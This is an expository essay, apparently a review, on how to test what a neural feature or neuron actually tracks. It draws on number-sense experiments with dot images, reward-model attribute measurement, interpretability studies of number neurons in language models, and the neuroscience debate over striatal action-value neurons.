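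Neuroscientists draw the same distinctions. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) separates sensitivity to number from specificity (not depending on other factors) and from invariance across formats. Studies of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, have found responses to number that hold across symbols and sets of objects, and across sight and hearing. But one experiment found that activity in overlapping areas depended on both number and the physical size of the printed numerals, which suggests that the two are encoded together. The paper suggests a way to reconcile these results, in which a group of neurons may encode several quantities and later stages extract number alone when a task requires it. A single feature in a language model could likewise fail an invariance test that a group of features passes.

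Invariance across the four forms of 4,000 mg rules out the spelling of the dose, but it doesn't show whether the feature tracks dose or danger, because the danger is also the same in all four.

### Counting dots

Psychologists and neuroscientists have worked through this problem with pictures of dots. They wanted to know whether people, animals and networks perceive the number of dots or a visual quantity that varies with it. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* (Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara, 2021) describes an experiment in which bees that had learned to tell numbers apart in the conventional way turned out, on further controls, to rely on continuous cues.

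Changing the number of dots in a picture always changes something else too, as DeWind (2014) explains in *The Neural Basis of the Number Sense*. If a picture goes from 8 dots of 100 pixels each to 16 dots, the total dot area doubles from 800 to 1,600 pixels when each dot keeps its size, and each dot shrinks to 50 pixels when the total stays the same. Similarly, for spacing, either the area of the field or the field area per dot has to change.

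Many test sets hold either item size or total area constant and let the other vary with the number of items. In *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, the baseline pictures keep every object at 50 × 50 pixels, so total area grows with number, as it usually does outside the laboratory. Another condition fixes the total area at 250,000 square pixels and shrinks the objects as their number rises. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) fixes total area in one set and total circumference in another. Each control creates a new confound. According to *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features in predicting fMRI responses*, when total area is constant, the area of a single item correlates at −0.89 with the logarithm of the number. A feature that responded only to small dots would therefore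 look like a number feature in that set.

DeWind's solution was to stop trying to hold everything else fixed and to spread the unavoidable changes evenly. It defines two new variables:

Size = total dot area × area of one dot

Spacing = field area × field area per dot

On logarithmic scales, number, Size and Spacing are three perpendicular axes, and every picture is a point in that space. The 8 dots above have a Size of 800 × 100 = 80,000. Sixteen dots with the same Size have about 71 pixels each and 1,131 in total, so the area per dot is smaller by a factor of √2 and the total area is larger by the same factor. Both areas therefore still vary with number when Size is held constant, but the design doesn't favour either as an explanation.

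The other visual quantities then follow by simple formulas, which Park and Huber (2022), in *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*, set out in full. With n for the number of dots:

log(total area) = ½ log(Size) + ½ log(n)

log(total perimeter) = ¼ log(Size) + ¾ log(n) + a constant

A researcher can therefore vary number, Size and Spacing independently, fit one coefficient for each, and identify a rival quantity by the ratio of the coefficients. A response to total area has equal coefficients on number and Size. A response to total perimeter has a coefficient on number three times as large as the one on Size. A response to number itself has coefficients of zero on Size and Spacing.

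DeWind tested 20 adults with 559 combinations of the three variables, asking on each trial which of two arrays had more dots. The fitted model passes

β₀ + β₁ log₂(number ratio) + β₂ log₂(Size ratio) + β₃ log₂(Spacing ratio)

through a cumulative normal curve to give the probability of choosing the array on the right, with an allowance for guessing. The last three coefficients make an arrow in the space, and the axis nearest to the arrow is the best single description of what the person was judging. For 18 of the 20 it was number, and for the other two it was total perimeter. Yet nobody's choices fitted any single quantity exactly. Applying the same axes to recordings from an area in the monkey parietal cortex, DeWind found neurons that encoded number, but other visual features were just as well represented.

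Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, gave the same kind of task to 40 students and 144 small neural networks. The stimulus set had 13 levels on each axis and ten images per combination, 21,970 in all. The networks first learned to reproduce images of dots without being told how many there were. A linear layer on top then learned to choose the image with more dots. The angles between the arrow and the two nearest axes were:

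| | Number | Total perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10.8° | 18.4° |
| Networks after one pass through the images | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.5° | 16.0° |

Number dominated in the students and in the fully trained networks, but perimeter came first early in training. Only five students showed no influence of Size or Spacing. Testolin and colleagues note that perimeter may have been prominent partly because its axis lies close to the number axis. By the formula above, the angle between those two axes is about 18°, compared with 45° between the axes for number and total area.

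The angles describe the networks' choices, which came from a linear layer that had learned to choose by number. Testolin and colleagues also examined the networks' internal activations. They measured how much the activation patterns differed between each pair of conditions and compared those differences with the differences in each visual quantity. In the best network after full training, the differences in number and in total perimeter had the same rank correlation with the activation differences (0.33). A regression on number, Size and Spacing still gave number by far the largest coefficient. The evidence that number was the leading quantity is therefore stronger for the networks' choices than for their internal activations.

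Park and Huber show how a response can rise with number while tracking total area. They passed dot images through filters that respond to local contrast and added up the output. The sum rose equally with number and Size and hardly at all with Spacing, which is the pattern expected from total area. When they divided each unit's response by the activity of its neighbours, as neurons are thought to do, the coefficients became 13.7 for number, 1.5 for Size and 0.8 for Spacing. In a plain sweep of number with dots of one size, the response would have risen both with and without this division.

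Like reversing a template, putting visual cues in conflict can expose differences that ordinary tests miss. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an untrained image-recognition network with the same network after training on photographs. A linear classifier used each network's activations to pick the array with more dots, with an accuracy of 84.5% for the untrained network and 85.4% for the trained one. A second task used arrays of black and white dots, and the correct choice was the array with the higher proportion of white dots. On pairs where that array had fewer white dots, accuracy was 49.9% (chance) for the untrained network and 60.6% for the trained one. The trained network still did poorly, but its lead was about 11 percentage points, compared with about 1 on the first task.

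Balancing a correlate doesn't remove its influence. Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012), in *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, arranged dots so that no single visual property predicted their number, and people's estimates still shifted with those properties. Szűcs, Nobes and colleagues (2013), in *Visual stimulus parameters seriously compromise the measurement of approximate number system acuity*, used some trials in which visual cues agreed with number and others in which they opposed it. Averaging over both kinds of trial can hide a strong dependence on the cues, so the researcher should fit a term for the cues or plot the two kinds of trial separately.

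Doses have the same structure as dots. A dose is a numeral times a unit, so two messages of the form "X mg" or "X g" can't differ in dose without also differing in numeral or unit. On a logarithmic scale, however, a researcher can treat dose (numeral × unit) and form (numeral ÷ unit) as independent axes. A feature that tracks the dose would have a coefficient of zero on form, and a feature that tracks the numeral would have equal coefficients on both.

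### When one edit changes several things

Dose is easy to vary because a researcher only has to change a number in the text. No single word or number sets how polite or urgent a sentence is, so researchers often ask a language model to rewrite the text, and the rewrite also changes other things.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They wanted to measure the effect of a single attribute on the score. In one example, a film review that starts with a vowel and is full of typing errors scored −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant and change nothing else, but it also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points.

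Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. Asked to restore the opening vowel, GPT-4o produced a clean review that starts with a vowel and also scores −5.6. The comparison is now between two corrected texts, and the estimated effect is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. In general, for a text that has the attribute, the estimate is

R(rewrite of the rewrite) − R(rewrite)

averaged over many texts, where R is the score. Nothing in the arithmetic requires R to be a reward, so a feature's activation could take its place.

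Reber and colleagues tested double rewriting by adding errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more errors, the single-rewrite estimate moved away from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. On real reward models, simply comparing longer and shorter answers gave much larger length effects than double rewriting did, so part of the "length bias" attributed to these models may come from how people measured it.

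The proof that double rewriting works assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute. Reber and colleagues treat only attributes that are present or absent. The natural extension to a graded sweep is to have the rewriter produce every level, including the one where the text started, and to compare only rewrites with each other. The first assumption is doubtful for a quantity like urgency, because a model that writes five increasingly urgent versions of a message will probably add exclamation marks and shorten the sentences. Those changes depend on the level, so they don't cancel.

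### Gradual edits to images

Text-driven image editors have a setting for how strongly to follow an instruction, and turning it up step by step gives a graded sweep. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler used this to darken a dog's fur in a photograph, then ran each version through three classifiers that distinguish cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs, another on dark cats and light dogs, and the third on light cats and dark dogs.

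Their score is the average absolute slope of the output along the sweep,

(1/m) × the sum of |slope at step x| over all m steps

A score of 0.01 means the output moves by one percentage point per step on average. Because the formula ignores signs, a curve that jitters at random can also score highly. Penzel and Denzler therefore add a permutation test. They shuffle the output values among the steps 10,000 times, recompute the score each time, and check how unusual the real ordering's score is.

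For a light-furred dog, darkening the fur gave scores of 0.0109 and 0.0110 in the biased classifiers, whose predictions flipped between dog and cat. The ordinary classifier scored 0.0099, and its prediction never flipped. Darkening the background gave scores of at most 0.0006. Yet all six results were significant at the 0.01 level, including a background score of 0.00006. The test shows that the output depends on the order of the edits, and with a deterministic network even a trivial dependence can be significant. It can't show that the edit changed only the fur, or that the classifier mainly uses fur.

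Penzel and Denzler measured outputs, but their methods for making inputs would work equally well for studying features. Besides using an image editor, they blended coloured patches into pictures of skin cancer at increasing opacity. A classifier whose training images of harmless moles often contained such patches scored 0.0053, against 0.0006 for the same architecture trained without them. They also photographed toy animals on a turntable, which changes the viewing angle without introducing editing artefacts, though the outline and shadows change too. Someone has to check the pictures made with the image editor, since Penzel and Denzler report cases in which it failed to make the intended change.

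### How strange may the inputs be?

Artificial inputs are useful because they can break correlations that usually hold, as the designs above do. If dose and danger nearly always rise together in real messages, a few dozen constructed messages that vary dose and danger separately can provide more evidence about which one a feature follows than a large sample of real messages.

The argument against random inputs is that a network may respond differently to inputs unlike its training data. For example, earlier work with random sequences had suggested that a recurrent network, which updates one running state as it reads, stores each item's identity in the direction of its activations and the item's position in their length. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested this account in a network that repeats English words.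 The length did shrink with position, but the direction also rotated, so the account needed revising. They then edited the network's internal state to swap one speech sound for another. The edits failed more often when the resulting word broke the sound patterns of English, an effect that random sequences could not have revealed.

In the dot experiments, Testolin and colleagues gave number, Size and Spacing equal ranges so that none would stand out, and trained the networks on images drawn from that same balanced space. They suggest repeating the work with images that match the statistics of natural scenes. Number might have less influence on a network trained on images where the three quantities have their ordinary correlations.

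If each higher dose makes a message less probable, a feature that responds to improbable text will activate more strongly as the dose increases. To control for this, the researcher can use a language model to compute the message's probability at each level and add it to the regression. Momeni and colleagues did something similar with recordings from the human auditory cortex. The response to each new sound in a word shrank with the sound's position, which could have been because later sounds tend to be more predictable, but the decline remained after they controlled for predictability.

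It also helps to break correlations in ways that occur in real life. People write about walking 8,000 steps, giving tablets to pets and taking drugs measured in micrograms, but not about walking 8,000 mg. A researcher can construct messages like the realistic ones, then search real text for similar messages in which a large number is harmless or a small one is dangerous. If the feature tracks danger in the constructed messages but not in the real ones, the claim should be limited to the constructed messages.

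## What can the shape of the curve show, and how should it be measured?

A response curve can rise steadily, level off, jump, or climb to a peak and fall again. The table shows the responses of four invented features, scaled to run from 0 to 1, at the five doses of the original sweep. The slope is the change in response per doubling of the dose, taken from the best-fitting straight line.

| Shape | 500 mg | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | Rank correlation | Slope |
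|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Saturating | 0 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Bell-shaped | 0 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither statistic reliably identifies the curve's shape. Rank correlation is the same for the steady rise and the saturating curve. The threshold feature has the steepest slope, although it only indicates whether the dose is above some limit. The bell-shaped feature scores zero on both statistics, although its value changes at every step.

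For a saturating curve, a more useful number is the level at which the response reaches half its maximum, which plays the same role as EC50 in the Hill equation. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) reports this half-saturation point for units in networks that imitate mouse visual neurons, with image contrast as the quantity. Well above the half-saturation point, a feature's activation gives little information about the quantity. The saturating feature in the table rises by only 0.05 between 4,000 and 8,000 mg, and a change of wording could easily hide that rise.

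The shape also depends on where the sweep stops. Without the top two doses, the bell-shaped feature would rise at every step. A claim that a feature is monotone therefore covers only the tested range.

### How bell-shaped units encode a quantity together

A single unit with a bell-shaped response curve can give the same value for two different quantities. In the table, 0.70 could mean 1,000 mg or 4,000 mg. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe the same ambiguity in neurons tuned to orientation and note that reading several neurons together can resolve it.

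Suppose three units respond to a number n with the value exp(−(n − p)²/200), where the peak p is 10 for one unit, 20 for another and 30 for the last. The unit that peaks at 20 has the value 0.88 at both n = 15 and n = 25. But the unit that peaks at 10 falls from 0.88 to 0.32 between those numbers, and the unit that peaks at 30 rises from 0.32 to 0.88. In fact

ln(a₃₀/a₁₀) = (n − 20)/5

where a₁₀ and a₃₀ are the values of those two units. The logarithm of their ratio is a straight line in n, so a later layer could recover the number from two units that each rise and then fall.

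Brains seem to use codes like this. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes neurons in humans, monkeys and birds that each respond most to a particular number of dots. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports a similar code in language models for the number of characters in a line of text.

A code can also look monotone or bell-shaped depending on which direction in activation space the researcher reads. If activations move along the half-circle (cos θ, sin θ) from θ = 0° to 180° as a quantity increases, the first coordinate falls from 1 to −1, while the second rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that quite different sets of tuning curves can give the same distances between activation patterns. So finding one bell-shaped feature doesn't rule out a monotone direction for the same quantity.

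Noise can also make monotone response curves look bell-shaped. Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, simulated neurons whose response rose or fell with the logarithm of a number from 1 to 5, and added noise. They then sorted the neurons by the number that had produced the largest response and averaged the responses within each group, as experimenters do. The averages were bell-shaped, with some neurons apparently preferring 2, 3 or 4. Without noise, half the neurons would have preferred 1 and half 5. Sorting the neurons by one set of readings and plotting a separate set would avoid this problem.

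### What does compression add?

Weber's law holds that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is a fixed fraction of its size. Fechner explained this by proposing that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so going from 500 to 1,000 feels like as big a change as going from 4,000 to 8,000. If a feature's curve is logarithmic, it is stronger evidence than a curve that only rises, because it matches a specific prediction about how magnitudes are encoded.

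Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, derive the prediction for an idealised model. The network represents n by one coordinate φ(n) between 0 and 1, read with a fixed amount of noise, and training rewards the network for telling numbers apart in proportion to their frequency p(n). The best code uses more of its limited range for common numbers, so φ′(n) is proportional to p(n). If p(n) is proportional to 1/n, φ(n) is proportional to log n.

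There is good evidence of compression in real models. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In Llama-3-8B, these distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with differences between the numbers' logarithms, but only 0.51 to 0.69 with differences between the numbers themselves. The distances in Mistral and Qwen models also matched the logarithmic differences more closely.

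But other properties of a number, such as its rarity, can also produce a logarithmic curve. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in web text and found that frequency fell roughly as n^−0.77. A number's rarity in bits is then about 0.77 × log₂ n plus a constant, so a feature that tracked only rarity would have this curve too. As a control, Cacioli used nouns matched to the numbers in frequency. The distances between these nouns followed meaning (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.66) much more than frequency (0.04 to 0.17). Rarity is therefore unlikely to explain the overall layout of number activations, though an individual feature could still track rarity.

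The choice of measurement can change the curve's shape. Suppose the activation is h = (q, 1) and the feature direction is φ = (1, 0). As q goes through 1, 2, 4 and 8, the projection of h onto φ is also 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is a straight line, but the cosine similarity is 0.71, 0.89, 0.97 and 0.99, which is a saturating curve. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports a compressed number line that appeared with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, but not with partial least squares, which finds directions that covary with the number.

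A model can show compression without having learned about numbers. In *Recognition ability of untrained neural networks to symbolic numbers*, a model with no number training had bell-shaped curves that were more symmetrical on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one, as in animals.

Curvature is most useful when a rival quantity predicts a different curve. In *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* (2022), Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them dots. Responses in the early visual cortex rose with the number of dots, whatever their size and spacing. But a rival quantity, contrast energy, predicted these responses better than number did. Contrast energy is the total strength of the light-dark variation in the image, and it grew roughly as the number of dots to the power 0.47. Number was the better predictor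 in later areas with bell-shaped tuning.

The early visual difference was consistent but small, with a median gain of about half a percentage point in variance explained. This is expected because Paul and colleagues compared logarithms. The logarithm of n^0.47 is 0.47 × log n, so only departures from the power law could distinguish the two.

### Breaks at meaningful boundaries

The usual daily maximum of paracetamol for an adult is 4,000 mg. If a feature's activation jumped just above that dose for an adult, and at a much lower dose for a small child, the difference would be hard to explain by the size of the number. A jump whose position depends on the meaning of the message is better evidence than a smooth rise.

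A break in one fixed place is much weaker evidence, because numerals themselves have boundaries, such as the change from one digit to two. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for breaks in six models. Activations for 9 and 10 were 1.4 to 2.3 times as far apart as those for other neighbouring numbers. A similar break appeared at 100, but there was none at 15 and at most a weak one at 150. Llama had the break at 10 even though its tokenizer encodes both 9 and 10 as single tokens, so the break doesn't require a change in token count.

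Cacioli also swept temperatures across the boundary between "cold" and "hot", at about 22°C, and found no break. Nobody agrees on exactly where hot begins, so this result doesn't rule out breaks caused by meaning. The freezing point of water might be a fairer test.

A dose sweep should keep the number of digits constant around the boundary of interest. The Tylenol doses that Scherbakov and colleagues used all have four digits. Their ibuprofen doses gain a digit at 1,000 and at 10,000, so a jump in the curve at either point might reflect the extra digit rather than the larger dose.

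### How many levels, and how many backgrounds?

Five levels are often too few to identify the curve's shape. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, recorded 57 neurons while monkeys saw 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots. Fourteen neurons fired more as the number of dots rose, and 17 fired less. For 28 of these 31, firing varied significantly with both the number and its logarithm. Over those five levels, the number and its logarithm correlate at 0.93, so most neurons that follow one will seem to follow the other.

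More levels help most where the candidate shapes differ. Doubling the dose each time covers a wide range with few levels, but a jump could occur anywhere in the 4,000 mg gap between the two highest doses. A researcher who suspects a threshold should add levels close to it, and some beyond the apparent top of the curve to see whether the curve falls.

Averaging over more backgrounds makes a curve more reliable and can eliminate an apparent effect. Nasr and colleagues reported that 9.6% of the units in one layer of an image-recognition network were selective for the number of dots, using seven images for each combination of number and picture style. When Zhang and Wu (2020) repeated the test in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, the share fell to about 2% with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. With seven images, 12.8% of units passed in an untrained network, and their average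 curves looked like those of monkey neurons.

Zhang and Wu concluded that the number units were a product of small samples. That is probably right for many of them, but the test also got stricter as images were added. To pass, a unit had to show a statistically significant response to number but not to picture style, and with enough images even a trivial response to style becomes significant. Reporting the size of each effect would have been more informative.

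A sweep can have a rank correlation of 1 even if the curve rises by only 0.0001 in total. The researcher should also report the slope and the number of backgrounds in which the curve rises.

### How often does luck produce a perfect order?

Sofroniew and colleagues built vectors for 171 emotion concepts. Suppose a researcher tries all 171 on a five-level sweep and reports the ones that rise or fall at every step. If the levels are exchangeable, meaning that all orders of the five readings are equally likely, then 2 of the 5! = 120 possible orders are perfect. The expected number of perfect curves by luck is

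171 × 2/120 = 2.85

or about 2.9. Many of the vectors are related, like "afraid" and "nervous", so lucky curves would tend to come in groups, but the average stays the same. Predicting the direction of each curve in advance halves it to about 1.4. Using seven levels cuts it to 0.07. Someone searching 400,000 neurons with five levels should expect over 6,600 perfect curves.

These figures are too optimistic, because the levels in a sweep usually aren't exchangeable. Similar numbers tend to produce similar activations in a network. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that similarity between numbers in language models mixes closeness in value with closeness in spelling. The readings along all directions are computed from the same activations, so if those activations change gradually from one dose to the next, most of the readings will too.

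We can work out how much this matters. Five levels give four steps, each an arrow from one activation to the next, and a direction's reading rises at a step if it points less than 90° away from that arrow. For directions chosen at random:

| Path of the activations | Share of random directions in perfect order | Expected among 171 |
|---|---|---|
| All five levels equally far apart | 1/60 | 2.9 |
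| All steps at right angles to each other | 1/8 | 21 |
| Every pair of steps 60° apart | 2/5 | 68 |
| All steps in the same direction | all | 171 |

The top row is the exchangeable case. In the bottom row a perfect order is worthless as evidence about any particular feature, since practically every direction has one. A permutation test that shuffles the levels doesn't solve the problem, because shuffling assumes exchangeability. (Slow drift in a neuron's activity causes similar trouble in brain recordings.)

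A better check is to put random directions through the same sweep and see how many do as well. Directions drawn evenly from the whole space have slopes that are easy to beat, because activations vary much more along some directions than others and an even draw mostly misses the ones with large variation. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter baseline in experiments that perturb activations. Its 40 baseline directions are made by subtracting one activation from another without pairing them by concept, so they reflect how real activations vary. For an emotion vector, a close equivalent would be a vector built from the same stories with the emotion labels shuffled.

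Selecting the best feature and scoring it on the same data also exaggerates the result. Wu and colleagues measured how well single neurons separated one concept from others, in standard deviations. In a representative model, the selected neurons scored about 6 on the data used to select them and about 2 on new data. A sweep needs a harder test than selecting on odd numbers and scoring on even ones, such as holding out whole templates. If the curve is smooth, the value at 18 is easy to guess from the values at 17 and 19, whatever the feature encodes.

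### Number neurons in 17 models

Wu and colleagues show how much these choices can matter. They studied 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, giving each the sentence "The number is n" with n from 1 to 40 and recording MLP neurons at the numeral. (Their main experiment found that the choice of units can create a false trend in steering.)

They first ranked neurons by the strength of their linear correlation with n on some of the numbers, then measured the top neuron's correlation on the rest. This held-out correlation was between 0.68 and 0.98 in every model, far above chance.

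The shapes found depended on how neurons were ranked. Ranking by linear correlation returned only monotone neurons in all 17 models. This was almost inevitable, because a curve that peaks near the middle of the range has a linear correlation close to zero. Wu and colleagues then ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve predicted held-out values. They counted a neuron as bell-shaped if the quadratic explained at least 15 percentage points more variance than a straight line and peaked between 5 and 36. Bell-shaped neurons made up 0% to 43% of the top 30, depending on the model, and every model had some further down the ranking.

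This criterion can count a neuron as bell-shaped even if its activation never comes back down. If a neuron is off for the one-digit numbers and on from 10 to 40, by my arithmetic a straight line explains 52% of its variance and a quadratic that peaks near 28 explains 79%, so the neuron would count as bell-shaped.

 

Spelling the numbers out is a good test for neurons like that, because "nine" and "ten" don't differ in their number of digits. Wu and colleagues compared each bell-shaped neuron's curve for digits ("17") with its curve for words ("seventeen"):

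| Family | Models | Bell-shaped share of top 30 | Mean correlation of digit and word curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |
| Phi | 2 | 13–27% | 0.59–0.68 |
| Mistral | 2 | 17–40% | 0.60–0.70 |
| Gemma | 2 | 0–23% | 0.51–0.69 |
| Qwen | 7 | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |

The correlations cover all the well-tuned bell-shaped neurons in a model, not just those in the top 30. They were 0.59 to 0.70 in Llama, Phi and Mistral, but randomly chosen neurons in those models had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51, so much of the agreement has nothing to do with being a number neuron. The margin over random neurons is better evidence that number neurons respond to the number and not to its written form. It was large in Phi and modest in Ministral-8B. Wu and colleagues' description of the neurons as "partly format-invariant" seems fair.

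Changing digits to words doesn't rule out every other explanation for the curves. Larger numbers tend to be rarer in both forms, so a neuron that tracked rarity could have similar curves for "17" and "seventeen". All the numbers also appeared in one short sentence, where they didn't count anything. Testing the same neurons while varying n in "I have n apples" and "I am n minutes late" would show whether their curves stay similar when the number gives an amount of something.

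## How have tuning curves misled neuroscientists?

Neuroscientists tend to name cells after the quantity their tuning curves follow, as with number neurons, place cells and action-value neurons. Critics have found that the tests behind these names also pick out simulated neurons that drift at random, units in untrained networks and transistors in a computer chip. Some of these criticisms have held up better than others.

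### Action values and slow drift

Suppose a rat can turn left or right for water, and each side pays out with its own probability, which the experimenter changes every few dozen trials. On a popular theory, the rat estimates how much reward to expect from each action (the action value) and tends to choose the action with the higher estimate. The usual model updates the value Q of the action just taken by

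Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

where R is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, a reward moves Q from 0.50 to 0.55 and a failure moves it to 0.45. Researchers fit α to the animal's choices, calculate both values on every trial, and regress a neuron's spike count on them. If exactly one of the two coefficients is significant, they call the neuron an action-value neuron. Several prominent studies using such methods reported that 10% to 40% of neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent action values.

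Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed that neurons with no connection to the task can pass the test for action-value neurons. They simulated neurons whose firing rate started at 2.5 spikes per second and changed by a small random amount after every trial, then paired them with action values from unrelated simulated sessions. The test labelled 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons, compared with just under 10% expected by chance. Simulated neurons that did follow an action value also passed 42% of the time, so passing the test did not distinguish the two kinds.

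The problem is that the value and the firing rate both change slowly, while the significance test treats each trial as new evidence. If a neuron happens to fire a little faster while the left value is high, both will probably still be high for the next several trials, and the test counts one coincidence many times. For two unrelated series of n trials, the variance of their correlation is roughly

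(1/n) × (1 + 2 × the sum over lags k of ρ₁(k)ρ₂(k))

where ρ₁(k) is the correlation of the first series with itself k trials earlier, and ρ₂(k) is the same for the second. Suppose ρ₂(k) is 0.95ᵏ for the action value, and ρ₁(k) is only 0.1 × 0.95ᵏ for the spike count, because most of its variation is noise. The sum is then 0.93, and the variance is 2.85 times what the test assumes. A test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them about 25% of the time. With two unrelated values to test, about 37% of neurons would pass for exactly one.

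More trials don't help, because the factor of 2.85 doesn't depend on n. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks in their simulation, just as many neurons passed by mistake. Making one of the series independent from trial to trial does help, because the sum is then zero however slowly the other one drifts. They therefore recommend mixing the reward probabilities at random, with a colour to show the animal which pair applies, and regressing on the probabilities themselves once the animal has learned them. In a simulation of this design, 59% of the real action-value neurons passed, compared with only 8.5% of the drifting ones.

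The firing rates of real neurons drift enough to cause false positives. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired simulated action values with recordings from two unrelated experiments. The usual test classified 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value neurons.

For data already collected, they proposed a permutation test. A neuron that tracks action values should correlate better with the values from its own session than with values from sessions on other days. The test therefore regresses each neuron's spikes on the values from every session and checks whether the result for its own session is unusually strong. They applied it to 214 neurons recorded in the ventral striatum and nearby ventral pallidum of rats in an earlier experiment.

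| Neurons | Significance level | Pass ordinary regression | Pass permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, follow an action value | 5% | 42% | 29% |
| Simulated, drift at random | 5% | 42% | about 10% |
| Recorded in rats | 1% | 32% | 3.6% |

In the simulation, the permutation test found only 29% of the real action-value neurons, compared with 42% for ordinary regression, so a low pass rate alone would be weak evidence that action values are absent. But if the recorded neurons had behaved in the same way, around 22% of them should have passed, though the stricter significance level makes this comparison rough. Only 3.6% passed, and about 2% would pass by chance, so these recordings show little sign of action values.

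### Value or preference?

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's second objection would apply even if neurons never drifted. An animal could learn the task without estimating values. It could keep a single number W, choose left with probability 1/(1 + e^−W), raise W whenever a left turn is rewarded or a right turn goes unrewarded, and lower it otherwise. A researcher could still fit action values to this animal's choices. Because the animal's policy, here its probability of choosing left, rises with the left value and falls with the right value, a neuron that follows the policy will correlate with both.

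The usual method labels a neuron as an action-value neuron if its activity correlates significantly with exactly one value. Policy neurons correlate with both, but many still pass because spike counts are noisy and a real correlation often fails to reach significance. If each test detects its correlation a third of the time, independently of the other, exactly one succeeds in 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 44% of neurons and both succeed in only 11%. In the simulation, the figures were 38% and 14%, so the method mistook 38% of the policy neurons for action-value neurons. Adding the animal's choice to the regression, a common safeguard, only lowered this to 36%.

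The suggested remedy is to replace the two action values, Q₁ and Q₂, with their sum and their difference. The covariance of Q₁ + Q₂ with Q₁ − Q₂ is Var(Q₁) − Var(Q₂), which is zero if the two values vary equally, so the sum and the difference can serve as independent axes, as number, Size and Spacing do for pictures of dots. A policy neuron follows only the difference, a state-value neuron (one that tracks the overall value of the situation) follows only the sum, and an action-value neuron follows both. With randomly mixed reward probabilities, this test accepted 32% of simulated action-value neurons, 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of drifting neurons as action-value neurons.

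Even this rule doesn't exclude every alternative explanation. A neuron's activity might track any weighted sum of the two action values, aQ₁ + bQ₂, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein point out that researchers must decide which combinations count as an action value before they can test for one.

### Do the action-value neurons survive?

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalysing their own recordings from eight brain areas in 27 rats. They first measured each method's false-positive rate on simulated neurons that had no link to value but were about as correlated from one trial to the next as the real ones (0.19 on average). Ordinary regression misclassified just over 10% of these neurons as value-related, about twice the rate expected by chance. In Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's simulation, the rate had been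 more than four times chance.

Shin and colleagues then ran four tests, each comparing the real data with a different kind of substitute data. Two tests replaced the rat's behaviour, either with behaviour from another session, as in the permutation test above, or with simulated behaviour. The other two replaced the spikes by splitting a neuron's spike counts into slow and fast waves, shifting each wave by a random amount and adding them up again. The resulting counts drift as much as the real ones, but at different times. On the simulated neurons, all four tests kept false positives to about 5%.

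In the real data, three of the tests still detected significantly more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The session-swapping test tended to detect fewer, but the number was above chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum.

Shin and colleagues argue that swapping sessions may be too strict a test for experiments like theirs. The better side always switched at the start of a block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials, so the values in one session resembled either those in another session or their mirror image. A real action-value neuron would then also correlate with values from other sessions, and the correlation with its own session would not stand out. How far this applies to the recordings reanalysed in 2018 depends on how similar those sessions were to each other.

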